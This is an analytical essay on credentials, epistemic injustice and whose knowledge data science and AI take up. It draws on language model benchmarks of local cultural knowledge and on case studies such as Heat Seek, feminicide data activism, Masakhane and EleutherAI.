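Established researchers could make up for absent colleagues by starting from what people need. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) examined how often influential papers did this. They read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most-cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences for every quality presented as desirable in research.

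Performance appeared as a value in 96 percent of the papers, generalisation (working well on new data or tasks) in 89 percent and building on past work in 88 percent. Quantitative evidence, efficiency and novelty each appeared in more than three quarters. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight percent mentioned no social need or effect, and 15 percent explained how the project was connected to a social need. One paper discussed possible harms, and another mentioned that there might be some.

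Another team might have annotated some sentences differently, but the gap between performance and justice is far too wide for such disagreements to explain. Pairs of annotators agreed 87 percent of the time about whether a value was present, which is moderate agreement after allowing for chance.

The gap is harder to interpret. A paper about a faster algorithm may help a hospital or charity that it never mentions. Highly cited papers are also those that other researchers found useful, so general methods probably outnumber applications among them. Birhane and colleagues had no comparison group of papers by outsiders. A self-taught author hoping to publish at NeurIPS might stress performance too, knowing that reviewers look for it.

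The papers in that study are now at least seven years old. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) extended the method to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. They defined ten values, including performance, fairness and societal implications, and used lists of words to detect each. Abstracts in computer vision and other AI fields emphasised performance, generalisability and novelty, much as the earlier papers had. Researchers in computing ethics and in the design of software for people were more likely to mention openness and less likely to mention novelty. Seven of the ten values became more common in AI abstracts over the decade.

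Researchers can use word lists to analyse far more papers than six people can read, but the lists are cruder. Jiang and colleagues' lists scored between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the value being detected, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Birhane and colleagues had tried automatic annotation and found that it favoured values that are easy to identify. Authors who value novelty often use the word "novel", but concern for hostel residents can be expressed in many ways. Abstracts also leave little room for such concerns.

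### Whose data newcomers learn from

Admitting new people to the field may not lead it to take up new problems if they all learn from the same examples. Van Geene's team argue that free online courses overwhelmingly use data from the United States and Europe, so they teach Western methods and priorities along with technical skills. For instance, the first assignment in Kaggle's "30 Days of ML" used data from the Titanic. Self-taught practitioners depend most on such courses, so by the time they enter the field they may have learned to see the same problems as graduates.

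Van Geene and colleagues also criticise the datasets university students practise on. Official data on housing and travel often omit informal settlements, migrant communities and unpaid care work. Students learn to deal with missing values by deleting them or filling in an average, and either method can erase the people who were hardest to record. Ethics teaching tends to concentrate on privacy, consent and storage, so students may not learn to ask what a missing value, such as a blank address, means.

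Over five years they developed a master's course in which students ask, at every stage of an analysis, who is in the data, who takes part and who has power over the result. Their essay, based on teaching and research at universities in Western Europe, explains how a curriculum could narrow the choice of problems. It doesn't survey curricula, so it can't establish how many courses do this.

### One settlement through four stages

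Lassen, Bjerring and Nielbo (2025) argue in *Silencing in data science practices* that silencing forms a vicious cycle across four stages of data science: collection, cleaning, model training and implementation. To show how such a cycle might work, an invented example can borrow the flood-prone Indonesian neighbourhood that van Geene and colleagues use to illustrate their own method.

Suppose a city has 10,000 households, and 1,000 of them live in an informal settlement without street addresses. The city wants to predict which homes will flood.

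*Collection.* Surveyors ask households about past floods. They reach 8,100 of the 9,000 households with addresses but only 400 in the settlement.

While cleaning the data, an analyst deletes every record she can't place on the official map, which removes half of the settlement's records. The settlement is 10 percent of the city but now makes up 2.4 percent of the data (200 of 8,300 records).

The model is trained mainly on homes with addresses. It predicts correctly for 95 percent of these homes and 50 percent of homes in the settlement. Its accuracy is 94 percent on the city's own data, which includes few settlement homes, but would be 90.5 percent across all 10,000 households.

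Officials send pumps and inspectors where the model predicts floods, so few go to the settlement. Inspectors don't record damage in places they don't visit, so the next dataset contains even fewer floods in the settlement.

The residents also find it harder to correct the mistake as the project goes on. A surveyor could have asked them where the water comes in. A data worker may have known why so many addresses were blank, but data workers have low status and the modellers may never have asked. Once the model is in use, a resident who says her street floods every year is contradicting a system that officials believe is 94 percent accurate.

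The cycle can be broken at several points. The analyst could report accuracy separately for each neighbourhood, which would reveal the 50 percent figure. She could also give each remaining settlement record more weight, though that would not recover what the other 800 households knew. Some omissions are bad luck. If the surveyors missed the settlement because a bridge had collapsed, nobody has silenced the residents. But if the residents have drawn their own map of where the water reaches and the city refuses to look at it, the case is close to what Dotson calls contributory injustice.

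A model trained on skewed records can do harm no matter who builds it. Lockwood (2026), in *Equity Bias*, cites a finding that diagnostic tools misdiagnosed women with liver disease at twice the rate of men, and attributes the disparity to training data drawn mostly from men. An all-female team with the same records could have built the same tool, although its members might have been quicker to check how it performed for women.

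### Testing language models on local knowledge

Language models learn mostly from written text, so their test scores indirectly measure what that text leaves out. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) built a test of more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. They separated widely documented facts about a region, such as major historical events, from facts recorded mainly in local sources, such as folk practices and the names of traditional instruments. Other questions, for example in mathematics, have the same answer everywhere.

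The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25 percent.

| Model | Same answer everywhere | Widely documented regional facts | Facts from local sources | Facts from local sources, asked in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 86.4 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 86.1 | 72.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 83.3 | 67.0 | 60.8 |
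| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1 | 79.4 | 62.5 | 55.7 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 70.9 | 80.0 | 57.0 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 37.5 | 38.4 | 29.5 | 35.4 |

The top four models, all commercial, scored on average 14.5 points lower on facts from local sources than on widely documented ones. But Gemini still answered three quarters of the local questions correctly, only six points below its score on questions that have the same answer everywhere. It did much worse when the same local questions were asked in English, perhaps because it had learned the facts from local-language text or because the translations lost some of the meaning.

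GPT-5.5 sorted the questions into these categories, and human annotators who checked a sample agreed with its labels 76 percent of the time. A more serious limitation for the study of non-formal knowledge is that the questions come from school, university, professional and licensing exams, which test knowledge that someone has already written down and made official. These exams would not cover a fisherman's sense of where the current turns in October, so the scores probably overstate how much local knowledge the models have.

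Uzor, Lemofouet and Anyanwu (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, got closer to community knowledge. They built their test from Indigenous cultural sources in six areas, had native speakers verify it, and used human judges as well as multiple-choice questions. They found that fluent language and cultural knowledge often did not go together, and that multiple-choice questions can make pattern-matching look like understanding. A company that checked only whether its chatbot wrote good Igbo could easily miss gaps in its cultural knowledge.

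In *TALES* (2025), models correctly answered 77 percent of questions about Indian culture in English and about 60 percent in Indian languages. When they wrote stories, they still misrepresented some of the facts they had answered correctly about, so more data alone might not fix the problem.

Oral knowledge is harder still to include. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (2026) points out that the knowledge of close-knit Indigenous communities may exist mostly as speech. It discusses a system that uses speech recognition to make recordings of rural people searchable. This could preserve a lot of knowledge, but somebody has to decide whom to record and what to ask them, and the expert systems of the 1980s left out a lot because of similar decisions.

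Wealthy countries also have knowledge that is seldom written down. *LocalBench* (2025) contains 14,782 questions about 526 counties in the United States, and many of the answers appear only in county newsletters, local forums or scattered municipal reports. Search engines rarely index these sources fully. Even in the United States, which leads the world in AI research, a county clerk may therefore know local facts that AI models lack.

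Other results are more encouraging. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tests models on what a teacher needs to know to teach young children to read. The leading models scored above 90 percent in both English and Kiswahili. Most of the companies that built them are far from East Africa, so developers can apparently fill some gaps in knowledge without many Kiswahili speakers on their teams.

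The cheaper models scored much lower in Kiswahili than in English. The two best models with under ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) scored 92 and 73 percent in English but 52 and 41 percent in Kiswahili. Models small enough for a phone or tablet, which a rural school is likely to depend on, averaged 47 percent in English and 24 percent in Kiswahili.

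Scores also vary by subject. *BhashaBench V1* (2025), which draws on Indian government and professional exams, reports that models did well on law and poorly on Ayurveda, a traditional system of medicine. This means the models know little of what Ayurveda teaches, whether or not its treatments work.

### Money, computing power and available data

Funding, computing costs, commercial demand and the availability of data could each produce much of this skew, whoever did the work.

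The availability of data is the best-supported explanation for which knowledge AI takes up. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) tested three models on the grammar and other features of more than 2,600 languages. Accuracy was low overall and rose sharply with the amount of digital material available in a language. On the general knowledge questions in *IndicParam* (2025), Gemini 2.5 averaged 58 percent across the Indian languages tested but scored 74 percent in Sanskrit. Sanskrit has very few first-language speakers but an enormous written literature, so it should have scored near the bottom if a model's knowledge depended mainly on having native speakers in the laboratory.

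A lack of data can also discourage researchers from studying a problem they care about, even one they have lived through, such as poverty. In *NLP for Social Good*, Karamolegkou, Borah and colleagues (2025) reviewed how language technology researchers have addressed social problems and found that work had grown unevenly across them. People rarely state their income in the texts that researchers analyse, so most studies of poverty rely on substitutes such as education or the average income of an area.

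Computing power explains part of the gap between large and small models. In *IndicParam*, general knowledge correlated strongly with model size (0.91 across 20 models). Hiring a Kiswahili-speaking engineer would not give a classroom tablet a faster chip, but she might persuade the company to train its small model on more Kiswahili.

Commercial demand limits what such an engineer could achieve. Birhane and colleagues found that the share of influential papers with authors at companies rose from 24 percent in 2008 and 2009 to 55 percent in 2018 and 2019. In the later period, 79 percent had either company authors or company funding, almost as many as had ties to universities. A company may turn down a tool for hostel residents because they can't pay for it, even when a former resident proposes it and everyone believes her about the need.

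These explanations partly overlap with exclusion, because the supply of data depends on what people have made the effort to collect. About 78 percent of the questions in *INCLUDE-2.0* had not been published as data before, although the exams already existed. Romanou and colleagues obtained the exams by working with native speakers and regional associations. Their project was led largely from European universities, so established researchers did fill part of the gap, but they needed people with local knowledge to do it.

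A funder could separate the effect of who the researchers are from the effect of money by offering the same grants, data and computing time to 50 established researchers and 50 capable people without credentials, and letting them all choose their own problems. If both groups made much the same choices, excluding the second group would still be unfair to its members, but the field would lose few ideas. If 20 of the newcomers and only five of the established researchers chose problems that nobody was working on, the difference would be a measure of what the field loses through exclusion. Some community projects have already chosen problems that companies and universities had passed over, but they had no matched group of professionals for comparison.

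## Case studies of data and AI work by people without formal standing

Some people without the usual credentials have built datasets and AI systems that others rely on. Tenants in New York have measured how cold their apartments get, and activists across the Americas have counted murdered women who were left out of official statistics. Volunteers have built translation tools for African languages and trained large language models. These projects give some idea of how outsiders persuade others to believe them, and what they give up to do so.

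### Heat Seek and New York's cold apartments

New York City requires landlords to provide heat from 1 October to 31 May. *Mamdani says NYC will investigate every tenant heat complaint starting this October* (Gonella, 2026) sets out the minimum indoor temperatures, which are 62°F (17°C) at night and 68°F (20°C) during the day when it is below 55°F (13°C) outside. Tenants whose homes are colder can call 311, the city's helpline, which passes their complaints to the housing department.

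Tenants know first-hand when their heating fails, but they have often struggled to prove it. *Epistemic Injustice in Technology and Policy Design* (Yousufi, Alexander and Parvin, 2023) describes how a complaint could fail at each stage. The department might close it because the landlord said the heat was back on. If the department sent an inspector, it warned the landlord but usually not the tenant. The landlord could then turn up the heating, and a tenant who was at work would miss the visit. The housing court wanted specific dates and details of how cold it had been, so lawyers asked tenants to log temperatures by hand.

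Heat Seek, a non-profit that dates from 2014 according to Route Fifty's *Checking on Landlords When the Heat is Too Low* (2019), replaced tenants' handwritten temperature logs with a sensor. Its team call themselves "civic hackers" on its *About Us* page. The sensor records the indoor temperature every hour, and the software adds the date, the time and the outdoor temperature and works out whether the landlord is breaking the law. Over a heating season of 243 days, the sensor takes 5,832 readings, compared with 729 for a tenant who writes down the temperature three times a day without fail.

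In the winter of 2015–16 the organisation put sensors in 73 apartments in 56 buildings. Heat Seek's *Past Pilots* reports that landlords made more concessions to tenants in three legal cases, which covered at least eight buildings. After seeing the evidence, one landlord dropped all his claims for rent and offered the tenant a rent-stabilised lease. In four buildings tenants showed the readings to their landlords, who soon turned up the heat. By the end of 2016 the data were also the basis of a lawsuit, which Brooklyn's borough president helped announce, according to The Habitat Group's *Legislation Allowing Installation of Remote Heat Sensors in the Works* (2016).

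Heat Seek reported these results itself, and it chose buildings that already had a tenants' association willing to go to court. Some of those tenants might have won concessions without a sensor.

### Credibility boosters

Yousufi calls tools like this "credibility boosters". Tech Square ATL's profile of his work, *When Systems Don't Listen, Data Speaks*, says they back up a claim with data, turn a subjective experience into tangible evidence, and shift authority from a person to a system that seems neutral. Heat Seek has cultivated that neutrality. Microsoft's *Heat Seek keeps the heat on this winter with data tech transparency* (2017) quotes Tristan Siegel, one of its first coders, who said the team were trying to be "a non-biased third party" and wanted to help landlords too.

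Yousufi and colleagues point out that a tenant's handwritten log contains the same kinds of information as a sensor log, only recorded less often, yet was much less effective at getting the heat restored. They conclude that this was because the tenant had a credibility deficit.

A judge might prefer sensor data to a tenant's own heat log for reasons other than a low opinion of tenants. A tenant has something to gain from the case and could write down false temperatures, whereas Heat Seek fixes its sensors to the wall with tamper-evident tape. Goldman would accept self-interest as a fair reason for caution. One lawyer in the pilot also described the sensor data as "much more digestible than manual heat logs, especially for judges", so a judge who is short of time may prefer it for that reason.

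The department's willingness to close complaints on the landlord's word is stronger evidence of a deficit, because the landlord has just as much reason to lie. It is less certain that prejudice against tenants caused the deficit. Yousufi and colleagues interviewed lawyers and people at Heat Seek and read legal documents, but they did not compare how officials treated tenants of different races or incomes. An experiment could show housing judges identical readings in handwritten logs from a tenant and a landlord and in a sensor printout. If judges trusted the landlord's log more than the tenant's, the case for testimonial injustice would be much stronger.

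Officials doubted residents' measurements long before Heat Seek existed. *A Vehicle for Research* (2009), a study of environmental sensing, quotes an employee of a data collection agency: "The public doesn't know how to handle complex equipment." A planner who also volunteered for a non-governmental organisation had found that people without science degrees "get educated pretty quickly" when a problem affects their own neighbourhood. The study recommended devices that need little expertise and let users authenticate their data, much like those Heat Seek later built.

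A credibility booster such as a heat sensor can lead judges to trust the reading without making them more willing to believe the tenant. A neighbour who is just as cold but has no sensor is no more credible than before, and might become less so if judges come to expect sensor logs. Yousufi and colleagues raise this danger and note that Heat Seek had reached only 58 buildings, in a city with hundreds of thousands. But a tenant with a sick child needs a warm room this winter, and it would be wrong to deny her a sensor just because sensors leave the wider injustice in place.

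### Heat complaints in 2026

The city has since created its own sensor programme, which Yousufi and colleagues say Heat Seek made possible. The Habitat Group's *Check HPD's Annual List of Buildings Subject to Heat Sensors Program* dates the programme's requirements from June 2020. Under the Rules of the City of New York, owners of selected buildings must send the housing department hourly sensor readings at least once every 30 days during the heating season, though tenants can opt out of having a sensor. New York City's *Heat Sensor Program Building List July 2026* (2026) contains 50 buildings. The NYC Comptroller, the city's chief financial officer, found that the programme and other enforcement measures reduced complaints the following season, but that the department was not using them effectively in 901 buildings that had lacked heat for seven years.

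Heat Seek's own position is less clear. Its undated *Purchase Now* page lists the sensors as temporarily sold out because of shortages during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Most tenants in cold apartments still depend on the helpline. City Limits' *How NYC Closed Tens of Thousands of 'No Heat' Complaints* analysed complaints from nine freezing days in January and February 2026, when the city received over 30,000 about heat and hot water, the most on record. The department flagged 58 percent of them as duplicates because someone else in the building had already complained. It closed the duplicates when it closed the first complaint, including nearly 10,000 that it closed after telephoning someone in the building.

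The department closed a complaint from Nicole Gallan, a tenant in Brooklyn, this way after another tenant said the heat was back. After City Limits wrote about her apartment, inspectors returned and found a broken radiator and an illegally cold bedroom. The article helped her get the problem recognised, as sensors had helped other tenants.

The rule on duplicates applied to everyone, and officials had a huge number of calls to answer, so this was probably not testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense. It was still a poor way to treat evidence. Unlike the followers of Goldman's guru, each tenant adds some independent information, because different apartments have different radiators.

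Gonella reports that, from October 2026, inspectors must try to visit the apartment of every tenant who gives a name when filing a complaint. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said the change came from tenants who had spoken at public hearings. City Limits' *NYC 'Heat Season' is Here, With Some Changes* (2026) confirmed on 6 October that the city's handling of complaints had changed with the new season. This remedy needs no sensor, because a tenant's word is enough reason to inspect. But it doesn't cover anonymous complaints, which many tenants file because they fear their landlords.

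### Counting killings of women

Activists in many countries of the Americas use the word feminicide for the killing of women because they are women. The Mexican anthropologist Marcela Lagarde widened the term to include the state's failure to prevent or punish these killings. Police may record such a death simply as a homicide, without noting that the killer was the woman's former partner or that she had asked for protection.

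In her book *Counting Feminicide* (2024), Catherine D'Ignazio, a data and design researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied people who record killings of women that are missing from official data. María Salguero, a geophysicist, began mapping these killings across Mexico in 2016. Dawn Wilcox, a nurse in Texas, compiles a national list called Women Count USA, and Helena Suárez Val has kept a record for Uruguay. Some of these activists have technical training, but few had an official role in crime statistics.

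Activists who record killings of women work mostly from news reports. An activist reads an article, decides whether the death fits her definition, looks for other accounts and enters the details in a spreadsheet or on a map. She may know from experience that "found dead at home" in a local paper is worth investigating further. Families, journalists and campaigners can use the resulting public record of named women. Salguero has testified about the killings before Mexico's Congress.

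Others can check the press reports behind each entry, which is partly why they can believe the activists. The newspaper serves as the third party, much as the sensor did in New York. But a newspaper may ignore the death of a poor or Indigenous woman, and then the activists may never hear of it. Their records can therefore correct an official count and still omit deaths that editors did not consider news.

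D'Ignazio, Suárez Val and the researcher Silvana Fumega also worked with activists on software for this task. One tool uses machine learning to find news articles that probably describe a feminicide and emails them to the activists. This reduces the searching they have to do and leaves the decision about each case to them. That matters because groups define feminicide differently, and a single definition would exclude cases that some consider central.

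Andrus, Ghoshal and Dasgupta (2025) report in *From Data Activism to Activism in a Time of Data-Centrism* that D'Ignazio describes the activists' use of data as "an opportunistic political alliance". The activists know that a row in a spreadsheet captures little of a woman's life, but also that officials find a count harder to ignore.

### When data weaken the activists who use them

Andrus and colleagues argue that such alliances often go badly for activists. They use "data-centrism" to mean the habit of ranking data above other ways of knowing. One of them saw it at a 2022 public meeting in Seattle, where community leaders had been explaining why nobody should trust data from a gunshot detection system. A panellist then defended the community's own plan by saying, "I have the proof right here, the data doesn't lie."

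The activist Sarah Hamid recalled that her group became obsessed with filling in the blank cells of a spreadsheet, and a week later asked themselves why they were doing it.

The first of the study's three cases concerns South Africa, where community groups carried out "social audits" of public services, mainly between 2014 and 2019. The Social Justice Coalition ran the first audit in Khayelitsha, a township near Cape Town. Activists requested official documents to find out what sanitation the city was supposed to provide, and then residents surveyed what was actually there. The survey brought neighbours together to compare their experiences, and some gained confidence from having evidence to support them.

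City officials, however, treated the report as an attack on their legitimacy and denied its findings. After officials responded to a second audit in much the same way, the organisers planned a third that nobody could fault for a lack of rigour. They had three days to collect and analyse the data before a meeting with elected officials. Residents offered explanations, some of them political, for why the services were failing. The available data could not easily support these explanations, and the organisers largely forgot them until the analysis was over. One organiser later wondered whether they had given the data too much weight relative to the residents' experience. A guide to social audits now warns of a "Data Trap", in which activists keep collecting evidence for officials who are determined to reject it.

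New York law sets an exact temperature, and a tenant using Heat Seek can take her readings to a judge who has no stake in the result. In the Cape Town audits, by contrast, residents presented evidence to the government they were accusing. Better data can help when a listener is unsure, but if the listener doesn't want to pay for toilets, the problem is different and may not be epistemic.

The Anti-Eviction Mapping Project began in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2013. Its first map showed that property speculators were exploiting a law meant for longtime landlords who wanted to leave the rental business. The speculators bought old buildings, evicted the tenants and sold the apartments. The project's members felt that the map left out what eviction was like, so they kept more of what residents knew by recording long interviews with them and mapping those too. They also built EvictorBook, which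 lets tenants look up their landlord's history of evictions. The data's users were mostly tenants, who already knew that evictions were a problem.

Stop the Sweeps, a group in Seattle, largely avoids statistics. Its members go to homeless camps that the city is about to clear, help people move and publish what they see. The city's online dashboard counts offers of shelter and pounds of "debris" removed. The group has reported that some offers were for places people could not use, and that the debris included a disabled person's mobility aid. An official number can evidently look authoritative even when it is absurd. For one quarter of 2023, the dashboard listed "1,631,455 million pounds" of debris, which would be 1.6 trillion. Presumably the city meant 1.6 million.

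Andrus and colleagues call this a refusal to argue on the city's terms. Yet they found no post in which the group explicitly discussed the dashboard, so the refusal is partly their own interpretation, and they don't show that it changed the city's policy. They also doubt that collecting rival data would add much, but a count of how many people had somewhere to sleep the night after a clearance might have helped a sympathetic councillor. The study shows convincingly how data work can crowd out other knowledge, but it can't establish how often that happens or whether activists without data do better.

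People can also apply the same ranking to their own knowledge. Yousufi, who worked on a project that asked residents to map flood risk from local knowledge, told Tech Square ATL that "people would dismiss their own knowledge" because they were unsure what counted as valid data. The project could therefore lose what residents knew even if nobody else disbelieved them.

### Masakhane and African languages

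Masakhane (roughly "we build together" in isiZulu) is a network, started in 2019, that develops language technology for African languages. Africa has some 2,000 languages, but most had little or no machine translation. Translation programs normally learn from large numbers of sentences that people have already translated, and companies had few of these for most African languages and little commercial reason to collect more.

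In *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020), Nekoto and dozens of co-authors described how the network divided the work so that people could contribute without knowing how to train a model. Some wrote or translated texts, some gathered and cleaned them, and others trained the models or judged the results. Beginners could start from shared code that ran in a web browser. In Namibia, one participant held sessions with Damara speakers to collect and translate phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers.

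The project produced translation benchmarks for more than 30 languages, with human evaluation for about a third of them. Native speakers were essential to this evaluation. The usual automatic score measures how closely a program's output matches a reference translation, so it can miss an error that changes the meaning or penalise a good choice of words. A native speaker with no training in machine learning can recognise both.

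Academic researchers accepted the work for a leading conference on language technology. Members of the network later published other datasets, including one in 2021 for recognising the names of people, places and organisations in ten African languages. By 2025 the network also had institutional backing, including funding for a hub to support African language data and tools.

Of these cases, Masakhane best supports the argument that excluding people also excludes the problems they would choose to work on. Its members chose a problem that large companies had mostly neglected, and they had knowledge that those companies lacked. But the network also included engineers, doctoral students and academics, who knew how to train the models and write a conference paper. A Damara speaker without such colleagues would have had no obvious way to get her phrases into the research record.

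### EleutherAI and open language models

EleutherAI started in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on Discord, an online chat service. OpenAI had just announced GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors, and offered access to it without releasing the model itself. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao wanted to build something similar that anyone could download and study. Leahy had tried to reproduce an earlier OpenAI model while a student in Munich.

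Their first major product was *The Pile*, a dataset of 825 gibibytes of English text from 22 sources, including scientific papers and computer code (Gao, Biderman, Black and colleagues, 2020). The group then released models of increasing size. GPT-NeoX-20B, from February 2022, had 20 billion parameters and was then the largest model of its kind that the public could download. In 2023 the group published Pythia, a family of models with copies saved throughout training, so that other researchers could study how a model changes as it learns.

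A professor who had never heard of the volunteers could check their claims by downloading a model, testing it and comparing the result with the published figures. Goldman recommends this kind of track record to novices, but here experts could use it too.

Skill alone was not enough for EleutherAI's volunteers, because training a large model takes computing power that few individuals can afford. They got it from Google's programme for researchers and from CoreWeave, a cloud computing company. In 2023 the group became a non-profit research institute with paid staff. Two years later it released the Common Pile, a large collection of public domain and openly licensed text. This addressed a serious complaint about the original Pile, which had included a collection of pirated books. Outsiders can also ignore other people's claims, and the volunteers gave the books' authors no say in how their work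 was used.

### Does open work replace a credential?

EleutherAI is good evidence that capable people can earn recognition in AI without an academic post or a job at a famous laboratory, but weaker evidence about what the field misses when it excludes people. The founders set out to reproduce something OpenAI had already made, using published methods. They differed from OpenAI on who should have access, but unlike the Damara speakers, they did not bring knowledge of a neglected problem.

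Their success also depended on the kind of skill they had. Open publication does much more for people whose knowledge is already in a form that a computer can test. A self-taught programmer can publish code that a stranger can run in an afternoon. A nurse who knows that a hospital's records undercount falls at night would need access to the records, permission to use them and probably help with the analysis before she could prove it.

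Volunteers also need a good internet connection and usually fluent English. Like people at the week-long data camp, they need free time, although a parent can join in from home.

Masakhane broke the work into tasks, treated translation and evaluation as research, and shared authorship broadly, so people without technical training could earn recognition. They still depended on others in the project for technical skill. On this evidence, open work by itself mainly benefits technically skilled outsiders, and everyone else needs collaborators willing to share the credit.

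### Research posts without a graduate degree

Universities can hire people for what they know from experience. Allard, Ferris and Lebovitch's *Towards Knowledge Justice* describes how hard it was to employ a researcher who was neither a student nor a postdoctoral fellow on their project about the history of sex worker activism in Canada. Ferris and some colleagues persuaded their university to create a new hiring category, "Community Researcher", for people without graduate training whose experience in a community makes them valuable experts on a research team.

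Unlike DataWorks, the Atlanta programme that teaches data skills on the job, the university hires community researchers for expertise they already have. Hiring them also removes a structural obstacle, because a professor who found an applicant entirely credible might otherwise have had no post to offer her.

The project also publishes scholarly articles as transcripts, with each author's words under their own name. Readers can then see whether an idea came from an activist or an academic, which gives some protection against the loss of credit that Davis describes. So far it has published one such article and submitted another.

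Allard and colleagues do not say how many community researchers the university has hired, how long their contracts last or whether the job leads to a better one. A researcher on a short contract may hesitate to contradict the professor who can renew it. The example also comes from research on sex work, where first-hand experience is obviously relevant. A data science laboratory would have to decide whose experience is relevant to each project, and might find it easier to hire another statistician.

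In *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy*, Ajmani, Bhatt and DeVito (2025) want research participants to have more authority even when they aren't employees. They argue that researchers unintentionally tell marginalised people that they are "worthy of being observed but not worthy of being observers". Their alternative, epistemic autonomy, is a person's ability to govern how they know themselves and how the world knows them. They develop the idea through six stories told by two trans women, one who runs an online community and one who is a researcher.

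In practice this means starting with a community's own vocabulary and adapting research methods to give participants more control. One proposal is to add "member-checking" to studies of online groups, so that participants review what researchers have concluded about them. This would help with contributory injustice, since a participant could object when a researcher replaced her terms with cruder ones.

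Their idea works best for questions on which people are the authority, such as their own gender. They also define "testimonial autonomy" as the ability to govern one's own credibility. This is harder to apply to data science, because a self-taught analyst is entitled to a fair assessment of her forecast but not to decide how reliable it is.

### Research partnerships

A partnership lets a community keep its own organisation while working with researchers on a shared project. *Community-driven data science practices* (Barreda, Diaz Eaton and colleagues, 2026) describes two in the United States. One began when residents asked for an analysis of their town's policing data. The other, VECINA, concerns pollution and flooding in Olneyville, a neighbourhood of Providence, Rhode Island, where many immigrant families live. Jenny Mercado and María José Gutiérrez Paz, two local women who had taken part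 in a leadership programme there, are co-authors of the paper. Gutiérrez Paz's account appears in Spanish, with Mercado's translation.

Olneyville lies beside a river that was once among the most dioxin-contaminated in the country. In Olneyville, 16.8 percent of residents have a college degree, compared with 80.2 percent in College Hill, the neighbourhood around Brown University. Olneyville has several places that flood repeatedly, while College Hill has one. The people most likely to have a degree therefore live near the flooding but seldom experience it on their own streets.

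Diaz Eaton, a mathematician who grew up a few miles away, asked possible partners, "What case do you have to make over and over again", and whether data would help them make it. This is a sensible way to let a community choose the problem. The paper openly accepts that residents may need numbers before anyone listens, arguing that people in power are more likely to respect a quantitative account of their experiences. To that extent, VECINA is another credibility booster, but one that residents helped to design.

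The partners aim for joint ownership and a clear decision-making process, guided by community needs, and they expect each side to teach the other. But according to the paper, the connection began when Diaz Eaton's sister, who worked in the environmental field, arranged a lunch with the director of a local river organisation. The paper says such personal connections are often the most fruitful. A neighbourhood where nobody has a personal connection to a mathematician is in much the same position as an author who needs an arXiv endorsement and has no supervisor to ask.

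Barreda and colleagues describe their own partnerships through personal accounts, which show what the work meant to the people who stayed with it. An outside evaluator could report whether other residents had heard of VECINA and whether the city has changed anything about flooding because of it.

### Consulting people and letting them decide

AI developers increasingly invite the people a system will affect to take part in its design, a practice researchers call participatory AI. It can involve a single survey, a series of workshops or a permanent seat on the body that decides whether to use the system. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of participation by how much power they give citizens. Consultation is fourth from the bottom of her eight rungs, because officials can listen to citizens and still do what they had already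 planned.

Sloane, Moss and colleagues made a similar criticism of machine learning in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They warned of "participation-washing", in which a company uses people's involvement to make a product look fair. They also pointed out that much participation is unrecognised work, since people improve AI systems by labelling data or simply by using them. Delgado, Yang and colleagues reviewed published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). They found that most projects consulted people about limited aspects of a design and seldom let them make the important decisions.

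New York's housing department could test the difference between consulting tenants and giving them power. City Limits reports that the department's inspectors already use an algorithm that tells them where to go next, based on the urgency of complaints and the inspectors' location. The department could consult tenants by asking what they think of the algorithm, or give them power by letting a tenants' committee decide what counts as urgent or whether a call to the landlord is enough to close a complaint.

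The choices would still be hard if power were shared. Many tenants want to book an inspection for a time when they are at home, but fixed appointments would stop inspectors from taking the quickest route, and other tenants might wait longer in the cold. A committee would have to weigh one group's convenience against another's. It might also attract people with free evenings and leave out the night-shift workers who miss the most inspections. But officials face the same conflict and have warmer homes, so these problems are not a reason to leave the choice to them.

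Consultation can work when developers sincerely want to know what participants think, although critics of participation sometimes imply that it is worthless. The migraine patients in Buchanan's study never controlled the software, but the team changed its design after learning what they feared. Consultation fails participants when developers have a reason to ignore their answers, because the participants can't do anything about it.

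A simple way to tell the difference is to ask what has changed. If 50 residents attend a workshop, the developer could publish each suggestion, what it decided and why. Residents' objections would carry weight only if they could also stop the project, or at least delay it. Masakhane's members had that power over their own work because they could choose what to build and leave if they disagreed.

### What selected cases cannot prove

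Heat Seek, Masakhane and EleutherAI are well known because they succeeded, so studying them has the same limitation as interviewing people who already work as data scientists. Employers and funders should give volunteers much more attention if four volunteer projects became famous out of only eight that started, but the lesson would be quite different if 4,000 started. Nobody has a list of the groups that broke up early, so the success rate is unknown.

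Researchers also tend to choose cases that others have written about. Andrus and colleagues considered six possible examples from earlier research and kept two, partly because these had enough public documentation. This approach would leave out a group of care workers who analysed their own rotas and never wrote about it.

A single success refutes the claim that people without credentials cannot do serious data or AI work. It can't show that they do it better than graduates, that their projects could not have succeeded with professionals in charge, or that prejudice held back the people who failed.

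Better evidence would not be hard to collect. A researcher could find all the entrants in the New York civic technology competition that Heat Seek won in 2014, record their credentials and see what became of each project. Heat Seek also ran out of sensors during its pilot and had to turn away tenants who asked for one. An organisation with too few sensors could draw lots among the applicants, then compare the heat complaints of tenants who got a sensor with those of tenants who didn't, to learn how much the sensor had strengthened the tenants' own testimony.
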